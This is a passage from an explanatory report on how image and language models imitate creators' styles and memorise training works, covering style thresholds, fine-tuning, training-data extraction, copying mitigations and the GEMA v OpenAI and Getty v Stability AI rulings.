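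They also assume that nothing else, including other artists in the training data, affects how well a model imitates an artist. They tested this by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten politicians who became well known after the model's release. They mixed 50 to 800 photographs of each politician with random training images, 10,000 in all, and trained on them once. The average score reached the target of 0.26 at 250 photographs, close to their method's estimate of 234.

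This is good evidence that the method works for faces. It is weaker evidence for art, because a model learns little about one politician's face from another's but may learn a lot about one Impressionist's style from the others. The scores in this test also rose fairly steadily, from 0.07 at 50 photographs to 0.21 at 200 and 0.34 at 800, so the threshold depends on what score counts as recognisable.

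Finally, the researchers assume that every picture contributes equally. They fine-tuned the model on 400 randomly chosen photographs of a politician, and repeated this 20 times with different draws. For five politicians, the scores varied by only 0.02 to 0.03 around averages of 0.30 to 0.38. But large random samples from the same pool will usually contain a similar mix of good and bad pictures, so this result does not show that individual pictures matter equally. In the 2024 version, the researchers noted that the model seemed to learn a face better from close-ups of one person than from crowded scenes.

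### One print posted 400 times

Suppose an illustrator has one popular print that appears 400 times in the training data and 150 other works that appear once each. Each caption is just her name. A count by caption finds 550 pictures. Deduplication reduces this to 151, because it keeps only one copy of the print.

Deduplication removes most of the pressure to copy the print. Before it, 400 of the 550 pictures that match her name are copies of the print, so the print makes up 73 per cent of the average picture that the model is trained to predict at its first step. Afterwards it makes up less than 1 per cent.

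The effect on her style is less clear. A count of 550 is above every threshold in the table, while 151 is below all the 2025 thresholds but above the 2024 threshold of 112 for classical artists. Taken at face value, the published thresholds suggest that deduplication would protect her style as well as the print.

But the thresholds probably include duplicates. Verma and colleagues describe searching captions and filtering the results, but mention no step that removes duplicates. The 151 pictures are all different works, so comparing them directly with the thresholds understates how exposed she is. Webster puts near-duplicates at almost a third of LAION-2B, which gives a rough size for the error.

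There is an error in the other direction too. About a quarter of the image links had died by the time the researchers tried to download them. For artists with fewer than 100,000 matching captions, they counted only the pictures they could still retrieve, so they probably missed some that the model had trained on. These are rough corrections for both problems in version 1.1:

| Threshold | Modern artists | Classical artists |
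|---|---|---|
| As published in 2025 | 208 | 304 |
| With pictures behind dead links added back | 281 | 411 |
| With a third then removed as duplicates | 187 | 274 |

On these figures, the illustrator's 151 works are about a fifth below the threshold for modern artists. The margin is not wide, because the calculation assumes that art repeats as often as other images, and popular paintings may repeat more. The true threshold is also lower if the model trained on only the 160 million images that Carlini and colleagues report, rather than all of LAION-2B.

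The starting figure of 550 is also doubtful because it counts 400 copies of one print as 400 different works, although the copies show the model only one composition and one set of colours. If a style is easier to learn from varied examples, the model learned it mainly from the other 150 works, and deleting the repeats changes little.

The threshold also cannot show whether an individual artist's style is safe from imitation. Verma and colleagues say that it applies to art styles in general and that they cannot estimate it for a particular artist, such as Van Gogh. Yet they suggest that it could serve as evidence in copyright claims, arguing that a model cannot reproduce a style that falls below it. The data do not support so firm a rule, because of the variation between artists and the problem of aliases.

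### Painters whose styles and works barely differ

For some artists, imitating the style produces something very close to a copy. Many of Piet Mondrian's best-known paintings are black grids with blocks of red, yellow and blue on white. A new picture in this style may be as close to one of his paintings as that painting is to several others. It might count as a copy under a fixed limit on distance, but probably not under the relative test that Carlini and colleagues used for small photographs.

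In the threshold study, the filter could not distinguish prints by the Japanese artist Kitagawa Utamaro from those by Tsukioka Yoshitoshi, also Japanese. If a caption names Utamaro but the print is by Yoshitoshi, the filter may count it as Utamaro's, so the count for one artist can include works by another. A model can also learn part of Utamaro's style from pictures he did not make.

### Styles learned from other people's pictures

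An image model learns to connect a name with a look from captioned pictures, whether the creator, a fan or an imitator made them. If hundreds of fans post drawings labelled with an illustrator's name, a model could learn her style from them even if the developer had removed all of her own works from the training data. Later models could also learn Studio Ghibli's style from pictures made with ChatGPT, if people post them with the studio's name and developers collect them for training.

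None of these studies trained a model only on imitations, so how well this would work is unknown. Verma and colleagues' filter would probably count a convincing imitation as the artist's own work, so their thresholds may already include some imitations. Even carefully checked collections contain works by other people. Of the 1,645 works that Frochte collected, the sources attributed 163, about 10 per cent, to a workshop, a school, a copyist or an uncertain hand. Among the 80 artists who had enough works for both tests, leaving these works out reduced the number with a negative gap only from 18 to 15.

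### Styles learned from a few examples

A model may be able to imitate an artist's style without any art in its original training data. *Opt-In Art* (2024) describes an image model called Blank Canvas Diffusion, which the researchers trained only on photographs, excluding paintings and related material. They then trained a LoRA adapter on a small sample of work that one artist had agreed to provide. In user studies and automatic tests, the adapted model imitated styles about as well as leading models trained on huge collections that included art.

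The result is consistent with the thresholds of several hundred pictures, which apply to pretraining, where an artist's works are a tiny part of a vast dataset. In the politicians experiment, the model likewise passed only once over photographs mixed with thousands of unrelated images, and it needed about 250 photographs. Training that concentrates on one artist can work with far fewer. The number of pictures needed therefore depends on the training method as well as the style.

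The researchers present their result as a case for opt-in training, since it suggests that developers can build a capable art generator without collecting artists' work from the web. The result also means that a user with a few of an illustrator's pictures can train an adapter to imitate her style without her consent, even if developers kept her work out of pretraining.

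## Fine-tuning a model on one creator

In 2022, someone fine-tuned an image model on a small set of pictures by the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and used it to make images that closely imitated her style. *StyleProtect* (2025), a paper on defending artists against such imitation, notes that the images then circulated publicly without credit to her. A model can learn to imitate a style from far fewer pictures in fine-tuning than in pretraining.

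### Why a handful of pictures is enough

The best-known method is DreamBooth. The user captions a few pictures with a rare token, as in "a dog in sks style", and training teaches the model to associate the token with the pictures. *DreamBooth* (2022) introduced the method for particular objects and pets, and tested different numbers of pictures for two subjects. Four worked best for both, and the researchers settled on three to five. Two pictures were sometimes enough to capture a subject's appearance, and occasionally one was enough.

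A few pictures are enough because the base model can already draw dogs, trees and evening light, so fine-tuning only has to teach it how these pictures differ from what it would have drawn anyway. Training is also much more concentrated on each picture than in pretraining. To make style adapters for SDXL, *Expanding the Content-Style Frontier* (2025) used three to five pictures per style and 1,000 training steps with one picture per step, so each picture came up 200 to 330 times.

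When a model is fine-tuned on a few pictures by one creator, the features those pictures share, such as a palette or a way of drawing hands, move the weights in much the same direction at every step. The model learns details found in only one picture more slowly, because the other pictures don't reinforce them. But with so few pictures, training soon returns to each one, and memorising its details also lowers the loss.

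Similar pictures make this worse. If all five of an illustrator's pictures show a fox in a red scarf, the training data has no example of the style without the scarf. A single picture gives no example of the style with different content. *Expanding the Content-Style Frontier* cites earlier work in which models trained on one style image often copied its content, and gives this as the reason for using several images.

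DreamBooth includes a safeguard, but it serves a different purpose. As the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains, the training minimises a combined loss:

loss = error on the user's pictures + λ × error on ordinary pictures of the same kind of subject

The base model generates the ordinary pictures before fine-tuning begins, and λ sets their weight in the loss. Without the second term, a model trained on one dog drew that dog whenever the prompt was "a dog". The second term keeps the outputs for ordinary prompts varied, but it does not prevent copying when the prompt contains the new token, because the first term trains the model to reproduce the user's pictures.

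An adapter also has plenty of room to store the pictures it is trained on. With a million trained weights and ten pictures, it has 100,000 weights per picture, compared with five and a half per image for Stable Diffusion in pretraining.

### When style learning turns into copying

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured how the size of the training set affects the start of copying. They trained small image models from scratch on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale photographs of faces. They counted an output as a copy if it was less than a third as far from its nearest training picture as from the second nearest. In a model with 4 million weights, good faces appeared after about 100,000 steps, however many photographs it trained on. Copies began to appear after about

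300 × n steps,

where n is the number of photographs. With 1,000 photographs, training could stop anywhere between 100,000 and 300,000 steps and give good new faces without copies. With 10,000, the upper limit rose to 3 million. On these figures the two times coincide at about 330 photographs, and a smaller set produces copies before it produces good new faces.

Each photograph comes up less often in a larger set, but this only partly explains the delay. When Bonnaire and colleagues repeated the experiment with the whole set in every step, so that photographs in large and small sets had been used equally often by any given step, larger sets still delayed copying. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) found the same roughly linear relationship and suggests adjusting the length of training to the size of the dataset.

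Fine-tuning starts from a model that already draws well, so the exact numbers do not carry over. But if the same pattern holds, an adapter trained on ten pictures starts copying them after little training, and the person training it decides when to stop.

A test on microscope images supports this. *Revealing Subtle Phenotypes in Small Microscopy Datasets Using Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 in four ways, including LoRA. When trained on only 10 images, all four versions tended to produce close matches to those images.

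### Extracting an artist's pictures from a fine-tuned model

People who share adapters and fine-tuned models usually name the base model, because others need it to run them. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, used the difference between the two models to recover the training pictures. At each denoising step, their method computes

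fine-tuned prediction + (w − 1) × (fine-tuned prediction − base prediction).

This formula exaggerates the effect of the fine-tuning, just as classifier-free guidance exaggerates the effect of the prompt. The value of w should be larger for shorter fine-tuning runs, because a short run moves the model only part of the way towards the new pictures. The software generates many images this way, groups similar ones and keeps the most typical image from each group.

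They tested it on models fine-tuned on 10 paintings by each of 20 artists from WikiArt. They also tested models trained on photographs of objects and models that people had posted online. In most cases, they recovered about 20 per cent of the training images, or about two of an artist's 10 paintings. This is a much higher share than anyone has recovered from a pretrained image model, but they were deliberately searching for training images. The method normally uses the training captions, although Wu and colleagues show that an attacker can partly reconstruct these from the weights. An artist could also use the method, since a recovered painting is strong evidence that someone trained the model on it.

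### Reducing copying in LoRA adapters

In *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (May 2026), Yu, Yang and colleagues compared ways to stop an adapter from copying its training images. One of their training sets was LAION-Art, about 1,000 art images chosen by an automatic search and quality filter. They repeated 50 images 50 times each, because copying is otherwise fairly weak and hard to study. They measured the SSCD score between each generated picture and its corresponding repeated image. The results therefore show how well each method prevents deliberately induced copying, and probably overstate how much an ordinary adapter copies.

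| Method | What it requires | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | Nothing | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Deduplication | Training data | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Differentially private training | Control of training | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Random tokens added to the prompt | Control of generation | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Optimised prompt embedding | Control of generation | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Altered guidance | Control of generation | 0.82 | 0.80 |
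| Steering away from training images | Control of generation and the training images | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Filtering the adapter, soft version | Adapter and base model | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Filtering the adapter, hard version | Adapter and base model | 0.49 | 0.52 |

After deduplication, the score was 0.71, still above the usual cut-off of 0.7 for a verbatim copy. This is surprising because exact repeats are easy to remove, and deduplication reduced the score for a set of portraits from 0.93 to 0.53. Either some repeats survived, or an adapter can closely reproduce an artwork after training on a single copy.

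Differentially private training limits how much any one example can affect the finished model. Formally, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible results, the training method M must satisfy

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

When ε and δ are small, the result is almost equally likely with or without a particular picture. The software caps each example's effect on the weights and adds random noise at every step. The guarantee covers only one example, though, and a picture repeated 50 times counts as 50 examples. The factor e^ε then becomes e^(50ε), or about 5 × 10²¹ for ε = 1, which gives no real protection. This may partly explain the modest fall to 0.69. The noise also reduced image quality, and this method had the lowest quality and prompt-matching scores in the comparison on both models.

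The method that produced the lowest similarity compares each picture with the training images as it is generated and steers it away from any match. People who download an adapter rarely have those images. Methods that act during generation also leave the adapter unchanged, so anyone who runs it without them can still get the copies.

Yu and colleagues propose a filter that needs neither the training images nor control of generation. It splits the adapter's change to each weight matrix into components that each map one input direction to one output direction, then checks how closely each component follows the main directions of the base model's weights. They reason that a general change, such as a style, mostly reuses directions the base model already relies on, while the details of a particular picture need unusual ones. The hard version of the filter deletes components that are no better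 aligned than random directions would be, and the soft version shrinks the poorly aligned ones.

Yu and colleagues tested the reasoning by splitting adapters trained on cartoon characters and portraits into well-aligned and poorly aligned components. The well-aligned components alone copied no more than the base model, while the poorly aligned ones kept most of the copying and produced worse pictures. After filtering, the LAION-Art scores fell to about 0.5. They treat this as a sign that memorisation is unlikely, but the usual range for template copies starts at 0.5, so some pictures probably still borrow a composition.

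They also tested 20 adapters from the sharing site Civitai, trained on anime characters, celebrities or well-known styles. Ten people judged which of five methods best suppressed the copyrighted character, and the filter came first for all 20. This test measures whether a character remains recognisable, not whether the adapter copies its training pictures.

### Readers' preferences for fine-tuned imitations of novelists

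Evidence on copying by language-model adapters is more reassuring. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) generated 1,000 samples from each of several fine-tuned language models and detected no copying of the fine-tuning data by those trained with LoRA, even when the data contained repeats. However, 1,000 samples per model is a small search, and the study did not test whether the output imitated anyone's style.

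*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with writers from leading American creative-writing programmes at imitating well-known authors' styles. Each writer received 20 excerpts by an author, a description of the author's style and an outline of a passage, and wrote up to 450 words in that style. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works, leaving out the passages that the writers and models had to imitate.

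The judges were 28 writers from the same programmes, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. They saw pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. In one task they chose the better-written excerpt. In the other they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to its style. They made 10,920 judgements in all.

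Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing the AI excerpt with the odds of choosing the human one. Since each judge had to choose one or the other, an odds ratio corresponds to a share p of choices for the AI excerpt:

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))².

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that judges chose the AI excerpt about 74 per cent of the time.

| Judges and question | Prompted models: odds ratio | AI chosen | Fine-tuned GPT-4o: odds ratio | AI chosen |
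|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' preference on both questions. Judges preferred the model's style to the human imitators' for 29 of the 30 authors. The amount of text by an author made no clear difference. Fine-tuning and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81. A commercial AI detector flagged 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones.

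The study compared the models with people imitating an author, so it does not show that readers prefer the models to the author. Each fine-tuned model wrote only one excerpt, so the last two columns of the table are based on 30 short passages. General readers agreed little with one another, although their overall preference was clear.

The researchers looked for verbatim text from the training data and found none. They also compared the model's excerpts with the authors' originals using ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1. The excerpts scored 0.16 to 0.23. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, summaries of book passages averaged 0.19 against the passages themselves, so the excerpts overlapped with the originals about as much as a summary would. These results support the view that the models imitated style without copying, at least in these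 30 excerpts, but they don't show what a model might reproduce over thousands of attempts.

### Recall of books outside the fine-tuning data

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, published in March 2026 by a team that includes Chakrabarty and Ginsburg, made those attempts. It covered 81 books by 47 authors and three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1. The researchers fine-tuned each model to turn a summary of a passage into the passage itself, then gave it summaries from books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They generated 100 attempts per passage and calculated

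five-word coverage = words of the book inside a matching run of five or more words / all words in the book.

A match could come from any attempt and any part of the book, but the software ignored phrases that already appeared in the summary. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.36 per cent, and no matching run was longer than 26 words.

For each of 15 authors, the researchers held out one or two books for testing and trained on the author's other books. Average coverage across the three models was 35.24 per cent. For the other 32 authors, they trained only on novels by Haruki Murakami, and coverage averaged 48.54 per cent. The two averages do not show which training method extracts more text, because the second group contains more bestsellers, such as *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*, and coverage rose with a book's popularity. When the researchers repeated the test with five randomly chosen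 pairs of training and test authors, the results were close to those from the Murakami-trained models.

After fine-tuning on Murakami, GPT-4o reproduced runs of up to 425 consecutive words from Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* when given only summaries. Fine-tuning on Murakami cannot have taught it Atwood's wording, and runs that long are far beyond chance, so the text must have been in the weights since pretraining. An experiment with Llama 3.1 405B shows this more directly, because Meta published the model both before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. The earlier version reached coverage of up to 92 per cent. Assistant training cut this to between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it again to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent.

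Training on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels brought out about as much text from *The Handmaid's Tale* as training on Murakami did, while training on machine-written stories brought out almost no long runs of matching words. The researchers argue that Woolf's novels are almost certainly in the pretraining data, so training on them strengthens the model's links to stored text, which new synthetic stories cannot do. But the synthetic stories also differ from Woolf's novels in style. A test with unpublished novels by human writers could show whether the training text must have been in the pretraining data or only needs to read like published fiction. Under either explanation, the recalled words come from pretraining.

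Much of the coverage is weaker evidence of memorisation than these long runs. With 100 attempts per passage, the models write roughly 100 times as much text as the book contains, so many common five-word phrases will match somewhere. The researchers estimated this effect by scoring fine-tuned models' output for one book against an unrelated book. Coverage averaged 11.10 per cent, compared with 7.36 per cent for GPT-4o before fine-tuning, so part of the increase probably reflects a change in how the models write.

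In the Murakami-trained tests, 76.6 per cent of the covered words lay in runs of five to nine words, and 5.6 per cent in runs of 50 or more. The long runs therefore covered roughly 3 per cent of an average book, against nearly 50 per cent for the headline measure. In the tests on held-out books by the same author, they covered well under 1 per cent. Results for individual books, all from GPT-4o, show why coverage alone is misleading:

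| Book | Fine-tuned on | Five-word coverage | Longest run in one output | Separate runs over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sally Rooney, *Conversations with Friends* | Rooney's other books | 45.1% | 21 words | 1 |
| Joan Didion, *Slouching Towards Bethlehem* | Didion's other books | 28.4% | 169 words | 60 |
| Emily Henry, *Beach Read* | Murakami | 38.0% | 17 words | 0 |
| Margaret Atwood, *The Handmaid's Tale* | Murakami | 72.3% | 425 words | 551 |

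Rooney's novel has much higher coverage than Didion's essays, but the model reproduced almost no long passages from it. Rooney's plain dialogue may be easier to match by chance. The Didion result is more serious for a creator, because a user who fine-tunes a model to write like her could publish Didion's sentences without knowing it. About 40 per cent of GPT-4o's runs of more than 20 words came from a different part of the book from the one in the prompt. Comparing an output only with the passage it was meant to imitate would miss these.

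The researchers also tested Cooper's objection that the summaries revealed the text. Across more than 73,000 combinations of passage and model, the overlap between a summary and its passage barely predicted the longest run of matching words. This answers the objection for long runs, but not for the short phrases that make up most of the coverage.

### Copying a style from reference images

Some image models can imitate an artist without any training on the artist's work. The user supplies one or more reference images along with the prompt, and the model's weights stay the same. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) describes one such method, called shared attention. Attention is the step in which a network determines how much each part of its input affects each part of the picture it is making. With shared attention, the new picture also draws on features of the reference images, and so takes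 on their colours and textures.

A single picture, whether used as a reference or for training, shows how one work looks but little of the artist's whole range. In an example from *StyleProtect*, one model received a single Monet painting as a reference for "a dog sitting under a tree in a park", and another had been fine-tuned on several of his works. The fine-tuned model imitated his style more faithfully and consistently. This single example does not show how large the gap is, and newer models may have narrowed it.

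A user can upload an illustrator's picture and have the model imitate her work even if the developer left that work out of the training data or removed it from the weights afterwards. A close copy made this way is not evidence of memorisation, because the user supplied the original.

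## When courts treat a memorised work as a copy

If a chatbot prints a song's full lyrics without permission, the songwriter can claim that the output is an unlawful copy. Courts must also decide whether the model's weights already contained a copy before anyone asked for the lyrics. Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that if the weights contain a copy, a developer may infringe copyright by making the model, and so may a company that downloads it, even if the model never outputs the work. They add that if the weights contain only information that could be used to produce a copy, the output may infringe but the model probably does not.

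Courts paid this question little attention until November 2025, when judges in England and Germany gave opposite answers a week apart.

### Nine song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, the German society that manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over nine lyrics, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". Its lawyers asked ChatGPT questions such as "What is the chorus?" and "What are the lyrics of" followed by a song title, and ChatGPT returned the lyrics with some changes. Some of the tests used GPT-4, and others used custom versions of ChatGPT built on GPT-4o, which the lawyers had described as experts who knew every song lyric and for which they had turned off web search.

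*Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), the published judgment of the Munich Regional Court, records that both sides agreed that the lyrics were in the training data and that the models sometimes return training text. OpenAI objected that GEMA had provoked the outputs by trying prompts repeatedly and using the "expert" instruction. It also said that nearly all the outputs contained errors, so could not show that the models stored the lyrics.

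OpenAI's objections about the prompts are a weak argument that the model didn't store the lyrics, because the prompts contained none of them. Repeated attempts might show that the lyrics were hard to obtain, but not that they came from somewhere other than the model's weights. The law firm Bird & Bird reports in *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* that the judges ruled out coincidence because the texts were long and complex.

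In GEMA's case against OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court held that the models contained copies of all nine song lyrics. Comparing the originals with the output of simple prompts was enough to prove this, and GEMA did not have to identify a particular block of data in the weights. OpenAI had argued that the model only strings together likely words. According to PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025), the court answered that European law covers reproduction "in any form", so it does not matter that the weights hold the lyrics only as probabilities. It was also enough that people could read the lyrics indirectly, through the chatbot.

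German law lets people copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rights holder has opted out. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court applied this exception to collecting and converting the training data, but not to the copies that training leaves in the model. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, reasoning that users do not provoke the copying by asking simple questions.

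The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and outputs, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. OpenAI must also disclose its revenue from the lyrics and pay damages. It had already withdrawn GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany in April 2025.

### Getty Images in London

The photo agency Getty Images accused Stability AI of training Stable Diffusion on millions of its pictures. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom (Tobitt, 2025, Press Gazette).

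The remaining copyright claim was about importing the finished model. British law prohibits people from importing or dealing in an "article" that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that this includes an article made abroad if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty accepted that the weights do not store its pictures, but argued that they were still an infringing copy because making them in the United Kingdom would have involved unlawful copying.

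Stability AI argued that an article has to be a physical object and that something that contains no copy cannot be an infringing copy, according to the law firm Wiggin (2025). Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the first argument but accepted the second. IRIS, the legal newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory, quotes her conclusion that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy".

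| | GEMA v OpenAI | Getty v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Nine named lyrics | Millions of photographs |
| Evidence of storage | Lyrics returned after simple prompts | None needed, since Getty accepted that the weights store no pictures |
| Legal test | Reproduction in any form, if people can perceive the work at least indirectly | An article that would have infringed copyright if made in the United Kingdom |
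| Ruling on the weights | They contain copies | They are not an infringing copy |

The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Munich judges decided whether a model contained particular works, while the English judge decided whether a model that stores no copies can itself count as a copy. Because Getty had accepted that the weights stored no copies, the English judge did not have to weigh evidence such as the near-copies of about a hundred images that Carlini and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion. A photographer whose picture was extracted this way could argue that the weights do store it.

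### The appeals

OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and Lemley and Cooper describe the appeal as still pending in July 2026. The Munich judges did not consult the EU's highest court because they thought European law was clear enough, although they noted that a Hungarian case already before that court would clarify the same rules. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court has since suggested, in a non-binding opinion, that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives answers that infringe copyright.

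The English judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. Tobitt quotes her as saying that the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty argues that an infringing copy need not contain an actual copy, so the appeal may not settle how the law treats a model that has memorised a picture.

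Where the training took place may also matter less in Germany than it did in London. In July 2026, LG München I (2026) ordered the music generator Suno, which GEMA had sued, to stop copying five songs and the chorus of a sixth in the United States to train its model.

### Whether the work is in the weights

OpenAI told the Munich court that its models hold only relationships between tokens learned from the whole dataset, not the training texts. It argued that the probabilities for a lyric arise only when the model processes a user's prompt, so each answer is newly made and OpenAI cannot know beforehand what it will be. In its view, "memorisation" describes only outputs that match training text, not anything in the weights.

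The claim that models learn only relationships between words is accurate for most works, such as *Sandman Slim*, which Llama 3.1 70B does not reproduce. But general knowledge of English cannot explain how the same model wrote out nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book.

GEMA answered the claim about prompts by distinguishing the model from the software that picks the tokens. Once training ends, the same prompt always produces the same probabilities. The randomness comes afterwards, from a setting that OpenAI chooses. It has little effect on memorised lyrics, because the probability of each correct token is often close to 100 per cent. OpenAI denied that its technology has such a separate step. But its argument works only if the probabilities come from the prompt alone, and a prompt that contains only a song's title cannot supply the lyrics.

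Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that a model is itself a copy of any work it has memorised. Their case has three steps:

1. A work is memorised if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model. If the match is too long for chance and the prompt did not supply it, the information must be in the weights.
2. The weights are a file stored on a physical device.
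3. American law defines a copy as a material object that holds a work in stable form "by any method now known or later developed", even if people need a machine to perceive the work.

Lemley and Cooper compare a memorising model to a "probabilistic jukebox". In their view, the model does not have to output the work every time, but the chance of a near-exact copy has to be high enough to rule out coincidence. They also refine the writer Ted Chiang's description of ChatGPT as a blurry JPEG of the web, since the memorised parts are sharp. The U.S. Copyright Office takes a similar position on fixation, although Lemley and Cooper point out that it cites no court decision in support.

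Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, dispute the first step. They argue that extraction depends so heavily on the researcher's prompts and prior knowledge that it does not necessarily show that the model contains a copy. They compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where the scan may contain information about the picture but a separate process has to turn that information into an image.

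Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate process, because the model under test writes the text itself. The prompt affects only whether the model outputs text it has already memorised. This argument is convincing for tests that check the method against comparable text the model never saw, but not for a method that searches for a prompt to produce any sentence the tester chooses.

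Oren Bracha objects to the legal step, arguing that copyright does not cover a physical copy that nobody reads. Lemley and Cooper sympathise with this view as policy but doubt that it is American law, because courts have protected unpublished letters and rejected the idea that a copy must communicate something to an audience.

### How easily the work comes out

Lemley and Cooper predict that American courts will find a copy in a model only if the work is easy to extract. Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, discloses that he has represented defendants in some of these cases, including *Kadrey v. Meta*, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Andersen v. Stability AI*, which a group of artists brought. He had no clients as of July 2026. The prediction is mixed for defendants. It implies that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of *Harry Potter*, but that models do not contain copies of most of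 the books they trained on.

Courts start from the requirement that a copy be stable enough for people to reproduce the work "for a period of more than transitory duration". They have applied similar rules to video games, where each player sees a different sequence of pictures. They accept that a game is fixed because much of what appears on screen repeats each time and comes from stored material. By contrast, a word processor can produce any novel, but only if the user types it. Whether a work is fixed therefore depends on how much the user has to supply.

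On this test, *Harry Potter* is close to a stored file, since the model reproduces the book every time it is given a few opening words. *Sandman Slim* is not in the model in any legal sense, as far as current methods can show. The difficult cases are works that the model reproduces about once in a thousand attempts. Lemley and Cooper think courts would probably see those as a set of ingredients, not a finished copy. The model does not store the 999 other answers, so it seems odd to say that it stores the one that matches.

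They also give reasons to doubt this. The matching answer may have a probability of one in a thousand while each of the others has a probability of one in 100 million, which makes the original 100,000 times as likely as any one alternative. If no other continuation is more likely, software that searches for the most probable text can return the original every time.

Lemley and Cooper's legal test has a serious problem, because the same weights could contain a copy or not depending on the software that reads them. The answer could also change when researchers invent a better extraction method. They accept that it will depend on the model, the work and the state of extraction research, but they also insist that memorised text is in the weights whether or not anyone can extract it. Their test therefore measures whether the text can be extracted more than whether it is there.

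The Munich court relied on simple prompts, which is close to the same test, so GEMA might have won under it as well. In the United States, though, a developer could still argue fair use if a court found a copy in the weights. This defence allows some copying, depending on factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market. In 2025, two California judges accepted it for training language models on books. A developer might also argue that a copy is too trivial to count if filters keep users from seeing it, but no court has yet ruled on that argument.

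Treating a memorised work as a copy would affect open-weight models most, because every download would make another copy. Lemley and Cooper see no policy reason to treat these models more harshly than hosted ones, and prefer a rule based on what models output. Creators have also asked courts to order the destruction of models, partly because removing a single work from the weights is difficult.

### Why copyright does not protect a style

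Copyright protects a creator's expression, such as the words of a novel or the lines and shapes of a particular drawing, but not ideas, methods or a general way of working. If the first painter to use thick, swirling brushstrokes could own that technique, other painters would need permission to learn from that work and build on it.

To infringe copyright, a new work must be substantially similar to the protected expression in a particular earlier work, so near-verbatim text can infringe as well as exact copies. American courts apply the same standard to derivative works, such as translations and film versions. Lemley and Cooper note that judges have therefore dismissed claims that all of a model's output is a derivative work of the books it was trained on.

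A new picture of an airport in a living illustrator's style will usually not infringe copyright, even if the style is recognisable and the picture scores high on style similarity. The illustrator has a better case if the picture takes her composition or one of her characters, since those can be part of a work's expression. Template copies are therefore more likely to infringe than new scenes in the same palette.

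Hollie Mengert may still have a claim for the copying of her illustrations during training. Whoever fine-tuned a model on them must have copied them, whether or not any output resembled one. In the United States, the main dispute would then be over fair use.

### Names, trade marks and lost sales

A creator may also object to the use of her name or mark. Getty won a small part of its English case because some versions of Stable Diffusion had put its watermarks on generated pictures, according to the law firm CMS. Weld (2026) reports in *Judge Lets Getty's TM Claims Against Stability AI Proceed* that a US judge let six of Getty's seven claims proceed in a suit over garbled versions of its trade mark. These claims help the owner of a known mark but do little for an illustrator whose imitators leave her name off the picture.

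Claims based on false attribution are uncertain too. In Munich, GEMA argued that ChatGPT had harmed the songwriters by presenting altered lyrics as theirs. The court rejected the claim, finding no serious harm to the writers' professional or public lives, according to MME.

The broadest argument is that imitations reduce demand for a creator's work. Under American law, harm to the market for a work counts against fair use. The Copyright Office has argued that this should include "market dilution", where a model's output competes with a creator's work without copying it. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* found it hard to justify copying books to build a lucrative tool that could produce an endless stream of competing works. He still ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not presented enough evidence of harm. Barceló (2026) concludes in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* that future plaintiffs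 must gather evidence about the market.

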